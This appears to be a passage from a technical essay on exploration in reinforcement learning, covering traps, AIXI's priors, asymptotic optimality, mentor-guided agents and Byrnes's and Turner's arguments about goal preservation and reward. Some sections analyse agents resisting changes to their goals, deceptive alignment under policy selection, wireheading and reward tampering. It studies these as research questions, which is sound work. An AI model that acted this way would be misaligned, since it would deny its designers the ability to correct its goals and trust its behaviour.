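In the earlier choice between a safe reward of 0.6 and an untried option, the worst result of a trial was one round without reward. Suppose now that the untried option is a trap with probability p. Trying a trap once pays nothing and ends all later reward. As before, the option pays 1 in every round with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability, 0.9 − p, it pays nothing but does no lasting harm.

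With γ = 0.99, never trying the option is worth 60. Trying it is worth

0.1 × 100 + (0.9 − p) × 59.4 = 63.46 − 59.4p,

because an agent that finds the option worthless but harmless can still collect 0.6 in every later round, which is worth 59.4. The trial is therefore worthwhile only if p is below about 5.8 per cent.

A longer horizon raises this limit very little. It is 6.6 per cent at γ = 0.999 and never exceeds 1/15, or about 6.7 per cent, because further rounds add to the possible loss as well as to the possible gain. For a very patient agent, the trial offers a 10 per cent chance of gaining 0.4 in every round and a chance p of losing 0.6 in every round, which balance at p = 1/15. Without the trap, a long enough horizon always justified the trial, but with it no horizon does if p is above 1/15.

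Exploration methods that do not plan do not account for p. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 and two options picks the untried one in 5 per cent of rounds, so its chance of trying that option within 100 rounds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. UCB is certain to try it, and posterior sampling is almost certain to, since the option yields a reward in a tenth of the worlds it samples. If p is 50 per cent, about half of these agents lose everything.

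The planning agent declines in that case, but it is not especially cautious. At p = 5 per cent, the trial is worth 60.49, so the agent takes a one in twenty risk of losing all future reward for an average gain of 0.49. It also cannot try the option a few times to see how often it is fatal, so it has to know p beforehand, and its decision to explore depends on that prior.

### AIXI and its prior

The potential influence of the prior is clearest in an agent that assumes almost nothing about its world. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical model of such an agent. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those that change over time, contain traps or never reset. Each environment gets a prior weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simpler environments count for more. AIXI updates these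 weights by Bayes' rule and chooses the plan with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but it shows what ideal Bayesian planning would lead to.

One standard for judging an agent like this is asymptotic optimality, which Tor Lattimore and Hutter defined. An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability 1,

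as the history h grows. V^π(h) is the discounted average of the rewards the agent can expect from that point on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and V*(h) is the same quantity for the best possible policy. The weak version of the standard requires only that the gap, averaged over all steps so far, goes to zero, so the agent may still make mistakes as long as they become rare.

Both versions measure the agent's performance only from its current position, so earlier losses don't count against it. An agent in an inescapable trap is therefore asymptotically optimal, because no other policy would do better from there.

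AIXI does not meet this standard. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, credits Laurent Orseau with proving in 2010 that it explores too little. If an agent gives up on an action, there is always a computable environment that matches everything it has seen so far, but in which that action later becomes the best one. Because the agent no longer tries the action, it receives the same observations there as in the original environment, so it behaves the same way and misses the improvement.

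*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of a Bayesian agent that stops exploring in this way. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either gives no reward before some unknown step i and a reward of 1 from then on, or never gives a reward. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the case where action 1 never gives a reward and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible step i, starting with 1/4 for step 0. Its discount factor is 0.9.

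At the start, trying action 1 once is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent has to explore. If it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets no reward, that rules out every i up to 100 and raises the probability of "never" to 102/103. Another trial, at any later time, is then worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, so the agent does better to take 0.5 forever. If action 1 starts giving reward at step 200, the agent gets half the reward it could from then on.

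A failed trial at step 9 or later is enough to end exploration. With γ = 0.99, the failure must come at step 99 or later.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what one wants from the agent. The agent achieves the best expected result under its prior, and it stops exploring because it now assigns less than a 1 per cent chance to action 1 ever producing a reward. Asymptotic optimality requires the agent to succeed even in worlds to which it assigns a very low probability.

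Jan Leike and Hutter found a more serious problem in 2015, when they constructed priors under which AIXI obeys almost any fixed computable policy, such as turning left at every step. Such a prior puts most of its weight on a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives the agent zero reward forever once it deviates. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects at least some reward from doing so.

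Suppose obedience is worth 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale and the agent gives a 90 per cent probability to the punishing world. Deviating is then worth at most 0.1, even if it would bring the maximum reward in a world without punishment, so the agent obeys. While it obeys, the two worlds produce identical observations, so Bayes' rule never reduces the 90 per cent. This happens even though the prior meets the usual formal requirement for a universal prior, which is to give every computable environment some weight.

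Less extreme priors also affect when an agent stops exploring. Aslanides simulated approximations of AIXI in a 10 by 10 grid with a single reward dispenser. One agent had a model in which there was exactly one dispenser, so it had no reason to keep searching after finding it. Another had a model in which each tile could well hold a dispenser, independently of the others. That agent kept exploring after finding the only dispenser, and its average reward was lower.

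### Why guaranteed learning is dangerous

Some agents do meet the standard that AIXI fails. One uses posterior sampling but sticks to each sampled world for longer and longer intervals, which makes it weakly asymptotically optimal. Another, Inq, explores with a probability that depends on how much information it expects to gain, and is strongly asymptotically optimal with ordinary discounting. Simple random exploration does not achieve this. If ε shrinks as 1/t, an ε-greedy agent can fail to learn about something visible only at exponentially growing intervals.

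Cohen and colleagues proved that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent makes every event either happen or become inaccessible, with probability 1, if the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no sequence of actions leads to near-maximal reward forever. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning unable to bring about its own destruction.

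More precisely, an event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan, followed for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. (This ε is unrelated to random exploration.) An event becomes inaccessible when no such opportunities remain.

The main step of the proof shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often. Suppose it carries out some plan only five times, although it keeps getting the chance to do so again. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the sixth attempt, and then gives maximal reward forever. This environment is computable and consistent with all of the agent's experience. The best policy there would make the sixth attempt and get a value of 1. The agent never makes that attempt, and because the real environment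 offers no way to get maximal reward forever, the agent's value does not approach 1. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second environment. The same argument works for any other finite number of attempts.

One of those plans leads to destruction. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, that chance is below 1 in 20,000 after 10,000 attempts. It goes to zero as n grows, so the agent can avoid eventual destruction only if the opportunities run out.

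The assumption is needed because an agent that had found permanent maximal reward could safely stop exploring. It is fairly weak, since it still allows maximal reward at infinitely many separate moments. Cohen and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, where an opportunity has to recur with positive frequency.

Researchers already knew that agents built for low regret in worlds without traps fall into traps in worlds that have them. Low regret is a demanding goal because the agent has to do nearly as well as it could have from the beginning. Asymptotic optimality is less demanding because earlier mistakes don't count against the agent, but pursuing it still leads to disaster.

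The theorem doesn't specify when the agent will be destroyed or incapacitated, so if ε is very small, the agent may last longer than anyone cares about. "Incapacitated" also covers some harmless cases. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would use the word for a chess program that has no means of destroying itself. The result applies only to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. A designer who rules out worlds where the sixth jump off a cliff leads to heaven can avoid the conclusion, but may be wrong to do so.

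One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. All three think it is reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk is no longer worthwhile.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent, Mentee, that explores by letting a mentor choose its actions, so it does not have to test dangerous things itself. The mentor could be a human or an existing system that people trust. When it is not exploring, Mentee plans like AIXI, choosing the actions with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

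The more information Mentee expects to gain from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. Its prior contains only a finite amount of uncertainty, so it cannot expect large gains forever, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. By then it can accurately predict the results of following the mentor, so it would notice if its own plans did worse and change them. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, provided its effective horizon stays bounded, as it does with a constant discount factor.

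The experiment placed Mentee, an agent that can defer to a mentor, in a 10 by 10 grid. Reward dispensers lay at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered one received −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred in about 7 per cent of steps. The test favours Mentee because only Mentee has a mentor that knows where the traps are, though the mentor is otherwise no good at the task.

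The tradeoff is that Mentee is not guaranteed to find the best policy, because it may never learn the value of a good option that the mentor never tries. The proof also does not show that Mentee is safe overall, because the mentor controls only its exploration. When Mentee acts on its own, it maximises expected reward, so it would take the gamble in the two-option example with p = 5 per cent.

A stricter rule is to take an action in a given state only after seeing the mentor take it there. Vanessa Kosoy showed that, in worlds with finitely many observable states, an agent following this rule has finite regret if the mentor always has some chance of picking the best action. The rule is of little use when situations rarely repeat exactly.

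The mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this when the mentor can recognise danger, because it interferes least with an agent that is otherwise doing well. But a mentor may have avoided a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger when the agent starts it.

### Pessimism

A pessimistic agent needs no mentor if it already has an option it knows is safe. It considers a set of plausible worlds and chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across them.

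Suppose the agent in the two-option example knows only that p lies between 1 and 10 per cent. An agent that treats all these values as equally likely uses the average, 5.5 per cent, and tries the option. A pessimistic agent assumes the worst case, 10 per cent. At that value, trying the option is worth only 57.5, so the agent stays with the safe option, which is worth 60. If p is really 1 per cent, trying would have been worth 62.9, but the pessimistic agent never finds this out because it can learn more about the option only by trying it.

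The result also depends on which worlds count as plausible. If they include one where both options are certain to be deadly on the first try, every choice has a worst case of zero, so the rule gives no guidance. If the designer leaves out too many worlds, the agent may overlook a real trap, because pessimism protects it only from dangers in the worlds it considers.

Another cautious rule is to take only actions that will probably let the agent return to where it was. An agent that requires a 99 per cent chance of return declines the untried option whenever p exceeds 1 per cent, no matter how large the prize, so it can turn down a risk well worth taking.

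### Short episodes

Designers can also free an agent from the trap by resetting the environment. Suppose they split a hundred rounds into ten episodes of ten, with a reset after each. An agent that plans across all the episodes can collect 0.6 in each of the first nine rounds of an episode and try the unknown option in the tenth. If it is a trap, the reset comes immediately afterwards and the agent has lost only 0.6. This plan has an expected total of 63.1 for any p, compared with 60 for never trying. The trial was too dangerous at p = 6 per cent without resets, but it is now worthwhile even if a trap is by far the most likely result.

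An agent that plans only to the end of its current episode always declines the trial, whatever p is, just as it did when the trial was harmless. Because its episodes are short, it avoids the trap but also never discovers that an option is good. A reset can therefore encourage or discourage exploration, depending on whether the agent takes later episodes into account.

Resets work only to the extent that designers can undo the damage, as they can when a car crashes in a simulator but not when a factory robot injures a person. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that most mistakes are recoverable, hoping that by adulthood the child can tell which unknown things are too dangerous to try. Resets also restore only the environment, so an experience that changes the agent's goals can still be a trap.

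## Why an agent might avoid experiences that would change its goals

The agents in the last two sections learned about the world but scored every outcome by one fixed reward function, so free information could not hurt them. When an agent learns its goals from experience, an experience can change what the agent pursues even if it leaves the world unchanged. Steven Byrnes argues that an agent that can foresee such a change will often avoid the experience.

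### From reward to desire

Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, describes a future model-based agent with two learning algorithms. One builds a model of the world from what the agent observes and uses it to find good plans. The other adjusts the agent's desires, which are part of its value function, in response to reward. A person who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, for example, uses only the first algorithm, while someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it also uses the second and gains a new desire.

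The second algorithm is temporal-difference learning or something similar. When each choice stands alone, it comes down to

V ← V + η(r − V),

where V is the agent's value for an activity, r is the reward that followed, and the learning rate η sets how far one experience moves the value. The rule needs an actual reward. If the agent only finds out that something would be rewarding, for instance by watching others, its model of the world changes but V does not.

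Byrnes's argument follows from this order of events:

1. The agent considers trying something new and predicts what would follow, including the effect on itself.
2. It predicts that the trial would bring a large reward, that the reward would raise V for the new activity, and that it would then keep going back and neglect what it pursues now.
3. It rates this whole future with its present value function, because the trial has not happened yet and so has not changed anything.
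4. If the future scores worse than carrying on as before, the agent declines.
5. Without the trial there is no reward and no update, so the agent meets the next such choice with the same values.

Byrnes calls this deliberate incomplete exploration, and says he avoids cigarettes for the same reason. Designers would welcome it in an agent whose desires they like, since it protects those desires from a flawed reward function, but would regret it in one whose desires they still hope to correct. An agent with access to its own code could get the same result more directly by lowering its learning rate or building a way to inspect and reverse updates.

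### A hundred days of fruit

Suppose an agent gathers and eats one fruit a day for 100 days. It values a raspberry at 1. It has never tasted a blueberry, and it values the first one at 1.5 for the novelty and any later one at 0.2. The reward function gives 1 for a raspberry and 10 for a blueberry. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single taste raises the value it places on later blueberries from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.1 × 9.8 = 1.18. That is more than it values a raspberry, so it gathers blueberries from then on.

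| How the agent decides on day 1 | Taste | Stay with raspberries | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only, present values | 1.5 | 1 | tastes |
| All 100 days, present values | 21.3 | 100 | declines |
| All 100 days, predicted reward | 1,000 | 100 | tastes |

The figure of 21.3 is 1.5 for the first blueberry plus 0.2 for each of the other 99. The planner in the second row correctly predicts that it would value those blueberries after tasting one. It declines because it currently values raspberries, and tasting would leave it with 99 fewer of them after the first day.

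That planner has no reason to avoid blueberries on day 100, because no days remain on which its changed goals could lead it to make worse choices by its present values. The best plan by those present values is to eat 99 raspberries and then a blueberry, for a total of 100.5. An agent that explores for information instead tries the unknown option early.

Switching off the value update for a day would also show why the planner avoids blueberries. It would then taste one immediately, because it could return to raspberries the next morning, again for a total of 100.5. An agent that avoided blueberries because they might be poisonous would still avoid them.

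### What the agent needs

The planner declines only because it meets several demanding conditions, and it would taste the blueberry if any of them failed.

The agent has to predict fairly precisely how an experience would change its values. At a learning rate of 0.05, one taste would raise the value of a blueberry only to 0.69. The agent would then go back to raspberries, so a single taste would be harmless and, because of its novelty, slightly better than none. Two tastes would be enough to make it prefer blueberries. To tell these cases apart, the agent needs to know roughly how large the reward is and how strongly it responds to reward, before it has tried the fruit.

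The agent also has to judge the future by its present values. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare two kinds of agent using Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would make its user useless to the real world but give them the most pleasant delusions. They write that an agent that maximises reward would enter the machine, while one that maximises a utility function over what really happens would not. The fruit planner resembles the second kind, because its goal is to have raspberries gathered, not just to be pleased with its fruit.

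Third, the agent must control its own exploration, which many current systems do not allow. Under an ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1, the agent is almost certain to taste a blueberry within 100 days, whatever it foresees. Its expected total, judged by its original values, is about 40 instead of 100. Policy-gradient methods give the agent somewhat more control because they draw actions from probabilities that the trained network produces. The network could in principle push the probability of tasting close to zero, although designers often add a bonus for randomness that works against this.

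Finally, the agent has to care about what happens later. If the example continues forever, the agent declines only if its discount factor is above about 0.38. This threshold is low because the damage starts the next day, and it would be higher if the change in values took longer to do harm. Byrnes gives the example of a man who is years into a disarmament project and desperately wants to prevent nuclear war. The man refuses a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is, because the project would suffer. Byrnes expects any AI that deserves to be called AGI to have desires about the future, since it would be ineffective without them.

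### Proofs about agents that can rewrite themselves

A more formal literature on goal preservation covers agents that can edit their own goals directly. The idea goes back to Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently intelligent system will protect its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions also pursue it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this is true. In its model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. A utility function u gives each history a score between 0 and 1.

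An agent they call realistic rates an action a after history h by

Qₜ(h, a) = E[uₜ(h′) + γVₜ(h′, πₜ₊₁)],

where h′ is the history one step later. The agent scores the future with the utility function it has now, uₜ, but expects to act on the policy it will have then, πₜ₊₁. An ignorant agent also uses uₜ but assumes that its present policy will stay in charge. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by that time.

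All three have counterparts in the fruit example, if one taste is enough to raise the value of a blueberry all the way to 10:

| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects to act on | Total if it tastes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | present values | present policy | 100.5 | tastes |
| Realistic | present values | changed policy | 21.3 | declines |
| Hedonistic | changed values | changed policy | 1,000 | tastes |

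The ignorant agent expects to eat one blueberry and go back to raspberries. It mispredicts its own behavior and ends up with 21.3 by its own standard.

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each type of agent. The hedonistic agent does best by switching to a utility function that gives every history the maximum score of 1, after which nothing it does in the world matters to it. They warn that it might then care only about surviving to keep enjoying its scores. The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification because it doesn't expect it to affect its later behaviour, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent only adopts policies that are still optimal by its original utility function.

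The proof for the realistic agent proceeds one step at a time. Suppose the agent could switch to a policy that would act worse, by the original utility function, after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so switching would lower its expected utility, and it keeps its present policy instead. Any policy it does choose is therefore optimal by the original utility function, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since the paper measures performance by the original utility function. The comparison with other agents is more useful because it shows that an agent needs both the right forecast and the right standard.

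Hibbard had already proved a narrower result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent chooses each action together with its own next policy, and he shows by contradiction that it never replaces its current policy. Another policy could be strictly better only by choosing better actions, but the current policy already chooses the best available ones by definition. The proof assumes a constant discount factor, an environment that can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and an agent that changes itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues dropped the last assumption and so ruled out harmful changes that the agent might make when two options look equally good. Hibbard also explains that such an agent can keep learning facts because it corrects its model of the world using past observations. It evaluates a change of goal by the future it expects to result, judged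 by its current goal.

These results have two limits that matter for exploration. First, Everitt and colleagues do not count the updates of an ordinary Q-learner as self-modification. They define a policy as a rule from complete histories to actions, so an agent that gathers raspberries until it tastes a blueberry, and blueberries afterwards, has followed a single policy. They also leave out changes that someone or something else makes to the agent. Applying the theorem to Byrnes's case therefore requires treating the value function as the agent and the learning rule as something that happens to it. That is a reasonable way to describe an agent that plans with its value function, but it is an extra assumption. Second, Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows how each action would modify it, which a real agent would have to learn.

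The other limit is that an agent can keep its original goal and still tamper with its reward, depending on what that goal is. In one example, an agent receives reward for winning chess games through a text interface and discovers a command that would set its utility to 1 forever. A realistic agent does not use the command, because it would then win fewer games. But the theorem does not rule out tampering with the chess program so that it gives reward for lost games. This would be wireheading, which changes the reward signal but not the utility function. If the utility function simply equals the reward received, a realistic agent has good reason to do it.

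Everitt and colleagues list exploration among the things a realistic agent may get rid of. Random exploration and posterior sampling usually lower expected utility by the agent's own calculation, so an agent that could edit itself might remove them. In the fruit example, the random picks reduced the expected total from 100 to about 40, so the agent would delete the code that produced them.

### The EfficientZero objection

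Critics of the argument find it implausible that the planner would decline the blueberry. The planner predicts that a blueberry would cause a large update, and because large updates come from large rewards, it has in effect predicted the reward. The critics see no reason why an agent would use that prediction to forecast changes in itself but ignore it when choosing fruit.

The critics' example is EfficientZero, which learns a model of its environment and plans by searching through imagined futures. According to *EfficientZero*, an explainer of the system, it plays Atari games about as well as people do after two hours of experience, on a set that excludes the games where reward is hardest to find. EfficientZero also uses its planning to train its value function. In the fruit example, a predicted reward of 10 would therefore raise the value of blueberries before the agent had eaten any, which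 contradicts the claim that values change only after the experience. The critics add that if EfficientZero avoided large updates, it could never have learned to play, because every good new plan it discovers can be expected to cause a large update.

*Why do you think that a model-based approach will outperform a model-free approach?* makes a similar point about the Go-playing program AlphaZero. It plans using a simulator of the game with a fixed reward for winning, so its target is winning regardless of what outer procedure tuned or trained it.

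One reply is that a planner can rarely search all the way to the reward. A chess program looks some moves ahead and then relies on a learned judgement of which positions are promising. If that judgement comes from real games, it can differ from the reward those positions would eventually lead to, and the program chooses its moves using the judgement. The critics accept that learned values and rewards can differ in this way, but see no evidence that they often do.

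A second reply is that an agent can foresee a change in its behaviour without estimating reward. People noticed that indulging a vice strengthens it long before they knew about the brain's reward circuits. An agent could likewise see that others who tasted blueberries stopped gathering raspberries, and conclude that the same would happen to it.

The disagreement is about what the planner adds up at the end of each imagined future. If it adds up predicted reward, it tastes the blueberry, and both sides agree that such an agent pursues reward. If it adds up values learned only from real experience, it declines. A mixture of the two favours the critics in this example because the reward for blueberries is so large. A weight of just over 8 per cent on predicted reward, with the rest on present values, is enough to make the agent prefer to taste.

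The critics predict that EfficientZero would take the blueberry, but nobody in the exchange reported offering it such a choice. The prediction is plausible, given how the system trains its values. It does not apply to every planner, though *When is reward ever the optimization target* credits the writer Gwern with the view that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do target reward.

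### When training selects whole policies

Some training methods give an agent that wants to keep its goals a reason to eat the blueberries. Suppose designers run many agents for 100 days each, add up each agent's rewards, and copy the agents in proportion to their scores. The agents themselves don't change during a run. An agent that gathers raspberries scores 100 and one that gathers blueberries scores 1,000. If the two types start out equally common, raspberry gatherers make up about 9 per cent of the population after one round and 1 per cent after two.

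Suppose an agent understands this and wants as many raspberries as possible over the long run. If it gathers raspberries now, the designers replace it with agents that do not share its goal. If it gathers blueberries, they copy it, including its preference for raspberries, and the copies can act on that preference once the selection stops. The agent therefore preserves its goal by collecting as much reward as it can. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper that Byrnes cites for a harmful form of goal preservation, calls this deceptive alignment.

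The two predictions differ because the update acts on different things. Under Byrnes's learning rule, which is closer to learning within one lifetime, eating a blueberry makes the agent value blueberries, whatever its reason for eating it. When selection acts on whole policies, which is closer to evolution, eating a blueberry makes the whole agent more common, including its reasons for eating the blueberry.

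Much of present-day training falls in between. Like selection, a policy-gradient update follows a scored episode, but it adjusts the network's parameters instead of copying the network unchanged. Its effect on the agent's goals depends on which computations it strengthens. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of someone who bites into a pizza after work. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as that it would be fun to see friends and that the pizza shop is nearby. Similarly, if an agent gathers blueberries because it reasons that doing so will serve raspberries later, the reward may strengthen that reasoning. It may also strengthen a simple habit of gathering blueberries, which would gradually weaken the original goal. Which of these happens probably depends on the algorithm and the network, and neither argument settles it.

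One suggested test would mix both kinds of update and tell the agent which one applies in each episode. An agent that knew how its training worked and wanted to keep its goals would collect more reward in the episodes used for selecting whole policies. Without these labels, it would have to compromise between the two strategies and would protect its goals less well.

### A strong default

Byrnes expects advanced agents to resist changes to their desires, because almost any long-term goal gives them a reason to. He calls this a very strong default but warns against treating it as inevitable. An agent with desires about the distant future can have other desires too, and some of these may lead it to accept a change or even look for one. People fear brainwashing, and some radical teenagers ask their friends to shoot them if they ever turn conservative. But people are also often glad that their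 desires have changed over the decades, and say they have grown wiser. Byrnes admits a cynic could reply that they had no choice and are making the best of it.

Many updates also help the agent achieve its current goals. Learned values partly store results that the agent would otherwise have to recompute each time, so an agent that blocked every update might become worse at finding raspberries. It would be better off blocking only the updates that would change those goals.

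An agent that is unsure what its goal ought to be can have a strong reason to explore. Suppose the fruit agent's goal is whatever its designers intended. It assigns probability q to their valuing a blueberry at 10 and probability 1 − q to their valuing it at 0.2, and it can find out which is true by tasting one. Leaving novelty aside, tasting is worth 1,000q + 99.2(1 − q), compared with 100 for eating only raspberries, so the agent should taste if q is above about 0.09 per cent. Tasting no longer threatens the agent's goal, because it provides evidence about the goal without changing it. This depends on how designers build in the uncertainty. Everitt and colleagues point out that if learning about values replaces the agent's utility function with a new one, a realistic agent will have an incentive to modify itself so that it no longer learns.

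Even a determined agent may fail to protect its goals, for instance because its designers control what it experiences. If it succeeds, it keeps the goals it had when it became able to foresee updates to them. Those goals depend on what it encountered first, on its training environment and perhaps on the random seed. For example, an agent that started gathering blueberries after tasting one on its first day would later avoid anything that might make it gather raspberries again.

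### Avoidance without reflection

An agent may also avoid a change in its goals without modeling its own learning. Suppose a game rewards an agent for jumping high, and long training has made it avoid anything that weakens its jump. The designers then add green potions that weaken its jump but multiply its reward by more than enough to compensate. The agent drinks one. The reward slightly increases how much the agent values drinking potions, but the agent also updates its world model to predict that green potions weaken its jump. Because it already has a strong aversion to weak jumps, this new knowledge may be enough to make it refuse the next potion, before its small new desire for potions can grow.

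Unlike the fruit planner, this agent tries the potion once, and it needs to predict only the potion's effect on its jumps. The explanation works if learning one fact about the world changes the agent's behaviour faster than one reward changes its values, and if the agent has learned to care about jumping itself. If it has mainly learned to predict reward, it will keep drinking the potion. The person who proposed this experiment had not run it when later asked about the result.

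Caution could also develop as a habit. In a varied environment, trying new things often leads to reward, so training strengthens an agent's tendency to explore. If exploring sometimes leaves the agent pursuing things that are bad by its earlier values, and it experiences this as a bad outcome, training could teach it to avoid new experiences that seem likely to change its goals while still exploring others. But training that rewards curiosity also pushes the agent towards untried ways of getting reward, including those it would have to avoid to keep its goals. Both tendencies could grow in the same agent, and their relative strength would depend on how often exploring had turned out badly.

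## Whether avoiding exploration keeps an agent from pursuing reward

Some proofs in reinforcement learning show that an agent will eventually maximise its reward, provided it tries everything. An agent that avoids certain experiences does not meet that condition. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that trained agents will mostly not pursue reward for its own sake. His critics think an agent will learn to pursue it anyway, from many small cases it cannot avoid.

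### What the convergence theorems require

After a Q-learning agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, it updates its estimate of the action's value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the step size α is between 0 and 1. *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits Watkins and Dayan with the original proof that these estimates converge to the values of the best possible policy.

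*An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) gives the conditions for convergence in problems with finitely many states and actions. For each state-action pair, the agent's step sizes over its visits to that pair must add up to infinity, while their squares must have a finite sum. The first condition lets an estimate move any distance from a wrong starting value. The second makes the steps shrink fast enough for chance variation in the rewards to average out. A step size of 1/n on the nth visit meets both, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64.

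No step is larger than 1, so the first sum can be infinite only if the agent visits the pair infinitely often. The theorem therefore covers only agents that keep trying every action in every state. The update rule doesn't make an agent do this. A constant amount of random exploration does, as long as every state stays reachable, but an agent that enters a set of states it can't leave can no longer try actions in the others.

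Suppose doing a task gives a reward of 10, and pressing a button that hijacks the reward signal gives 100. If the agent's starting estimate for the button is 0 and it never explores, it never presses the button, so the estimate stays at 0. If the starting estimate is 200, the agent presses the button at once, finds that it gives 100, and keeps pressing. Without exploration, what the agent pursues depends on its starting estimates as well as on the reward function.

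An agent that violates the condition may still end up pursuing reward, because the theorem does not cover such agents. This is more likely with a neural network than with a table of values, because neural networks generalise. An agent that has received reward for pressing other buttons may come to value this one before ever pressing it.

### Turner's claim

Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, says the field's central idea is to specify what an agent should want, using a reward function that encodes the desired outcome. Turner rejects this description in *Reward is not the optimization target*. In his view, reward changes the agent's network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations, and any goals the agent has result from those changes.

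He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. This definition is behavioural, so the agent doesn't have to represent reward explicitly, and nobody can recognise a reward optimiser in an environment where the task and the reward always go together.

Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising trash and carrying it. Once the robot learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, but that would only make it more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to deal with trash. Turner sees no reason why the robot would want this, since training has strengthened its interest in trash and has not given it an interest in being updated.

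In response to the objection that training selects for agents that get high reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours reaching the goal, reaching red objects and getting reward. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that try to maximise it.

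Convergence theorems seem to contradict Turner, but he argues that no real-world agent meets their conditions. He illustrates this with value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every state. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world, 100 steps away, gives a single reward of 1,000, and staying at home gives 1 per step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the value from home of going for the drug is 1,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 366, and the value of staying home forever is 100, so the agent leaves for the drug. This conclusion does not carry over to an agent that learns from its own experience, because it has to make the trip before the reward can affect its value estimates. Turner says that an agent that tried every action even once would quickly kill itself, so general agents will not explore that way and need never try wireheading.

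Policy-gradient methods can also neglect an action that the agent hardly ever takes. Suppose an agent can do its task for a reward of 1 or tamper with the reward signal for 100, and a single parameter θ sets the probability of tampering, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶿ). The expected reward is 100p + (1 − p), and its slope with respect to θ is

99p(1 − p).

At p = 1/2 the slope is 24.75. At p = one in a million it is about 0.0001, roughly 250,000 times smaller, so training barely pushes the agent towards tampering, even though the reward for it is large. But the average push is still positive, so a long enough run would lead the agent to tamper unless something keeps p low. A foresighted agent that does not want to become a tamperer could keep p low itself.

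In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, including the widely used algorithms PPO and REINFORCE. He expects similar conclusions to hold for many model-based agents, though not for AIXI, which maximises reward by definition. Byrnes would instead have written about model-based agents that learn continually, a class in which he includes people, and would have claimed only that such an agent won't necessarily try to maximise reward. Turner's main argument holds only if training has not strengthened the agent's thoughts about reward, while Byrnes's holds only if the agent can foresee how an experience would change it.

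Turner has since partly conceded the first point. He had argued that an agent that cleans up in a blue room is no more likely to start thinking about reward than about blue walls, so training has no reward-focused thoughts to strengthen. In 2025 he wrote that he had not understood how pretraining changes this. A language model has already been trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning starts, and training on human feedback may well strengthen thoughts about reward. He now considers this an empirical question.

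### Common gaps and rare gaps

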